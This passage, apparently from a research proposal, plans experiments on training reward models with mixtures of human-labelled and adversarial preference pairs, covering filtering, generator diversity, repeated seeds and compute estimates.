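Comparing the two series would show whether the share or the number of adversarial pairs matters more. If reward models perform best at a 10% share in both series, the share probably matters more. If they perform best with about 2,000 adversarial pairs in both, which is a 5% share in one series and 10% in the other, the number probably matters more, as Bukharin and colleagues' explanation of overfitting would predict.

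The top and bottom rows also compare two ways to expand a set of 20,000 human-labelled pairs, by adding 20,000 more or by adding 20,000 adversarial pairs. If the extra human-labelled pairs improve robustness just as much, a developer may not need adversarial pairs.

**Filtering.** Each mixture with adversarial pairs needs a filtered and an unfiltered version. The developer has to replace the pairs that the filter removes, or filtering will also lower the adversarial share. If the filter keeps three quarters of the candidates, the developer needs about 26,700 candidates to get 20,000 pairs. If the best adversarial share is higher with filtered pairs than with unfiltered ones, wrong labels were probably part of the reason larger shares were harmful.

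The training pairs should come from at least two generators, and the test pairs from a generator not used in training. To test whether repetition causes the decline, the developer can also compare reward models trained on pairs from one generator with those trained on the same number of pairs from several. The developer should test the reward models on ordinary human-labelled pairs and new attacks, and measure the quality of the policies trained with them, because the share of synthetic pairs that does best on one measure may do badly on another.

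**Repeated runs.** Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different reward models. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the difference between two mixtures is about 1.5 points with five runs of each mixture. With two runs of each it is about 4.3 points, largely because two runs give a very poor estimate of how much the scores vary. With two runs, it would be hard to tell apart the gains of 0.8 and 2.2 points on flaws other than each model's worst after fine-tuning on the legal pairs.

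The two series contain nine different mixtures, because the bottom row is the same in both. Seven include adversarial pairs and need two versions, which brings the total to 16. Five runs on each would produce 80 reward models. At the 32 processor-hours that Bukharin and colleagues needed for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, training them would take about 2,600 processor-hours, though larger training sets could take longer. Training one policy for each mixture would add about 3,100. The total is less than the roughly 9,650 processor-hours that Banerjee and colleagues used, although their processors were slower.

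The developer also has to decide how long to train. If every reward model trains on each pair once, those with 40,000 pairs get twice as many updates as those with 20,000. If they all get the same number of updates, the smaller datasets have to be repeated. A third series could avoid this problem by training every model on the same 20,000 human-labelled and 20,000 adversarial pairs, for the same number of updates, and changing only the weight w in the loss. This series would match the formula for the mixed loss most closely.
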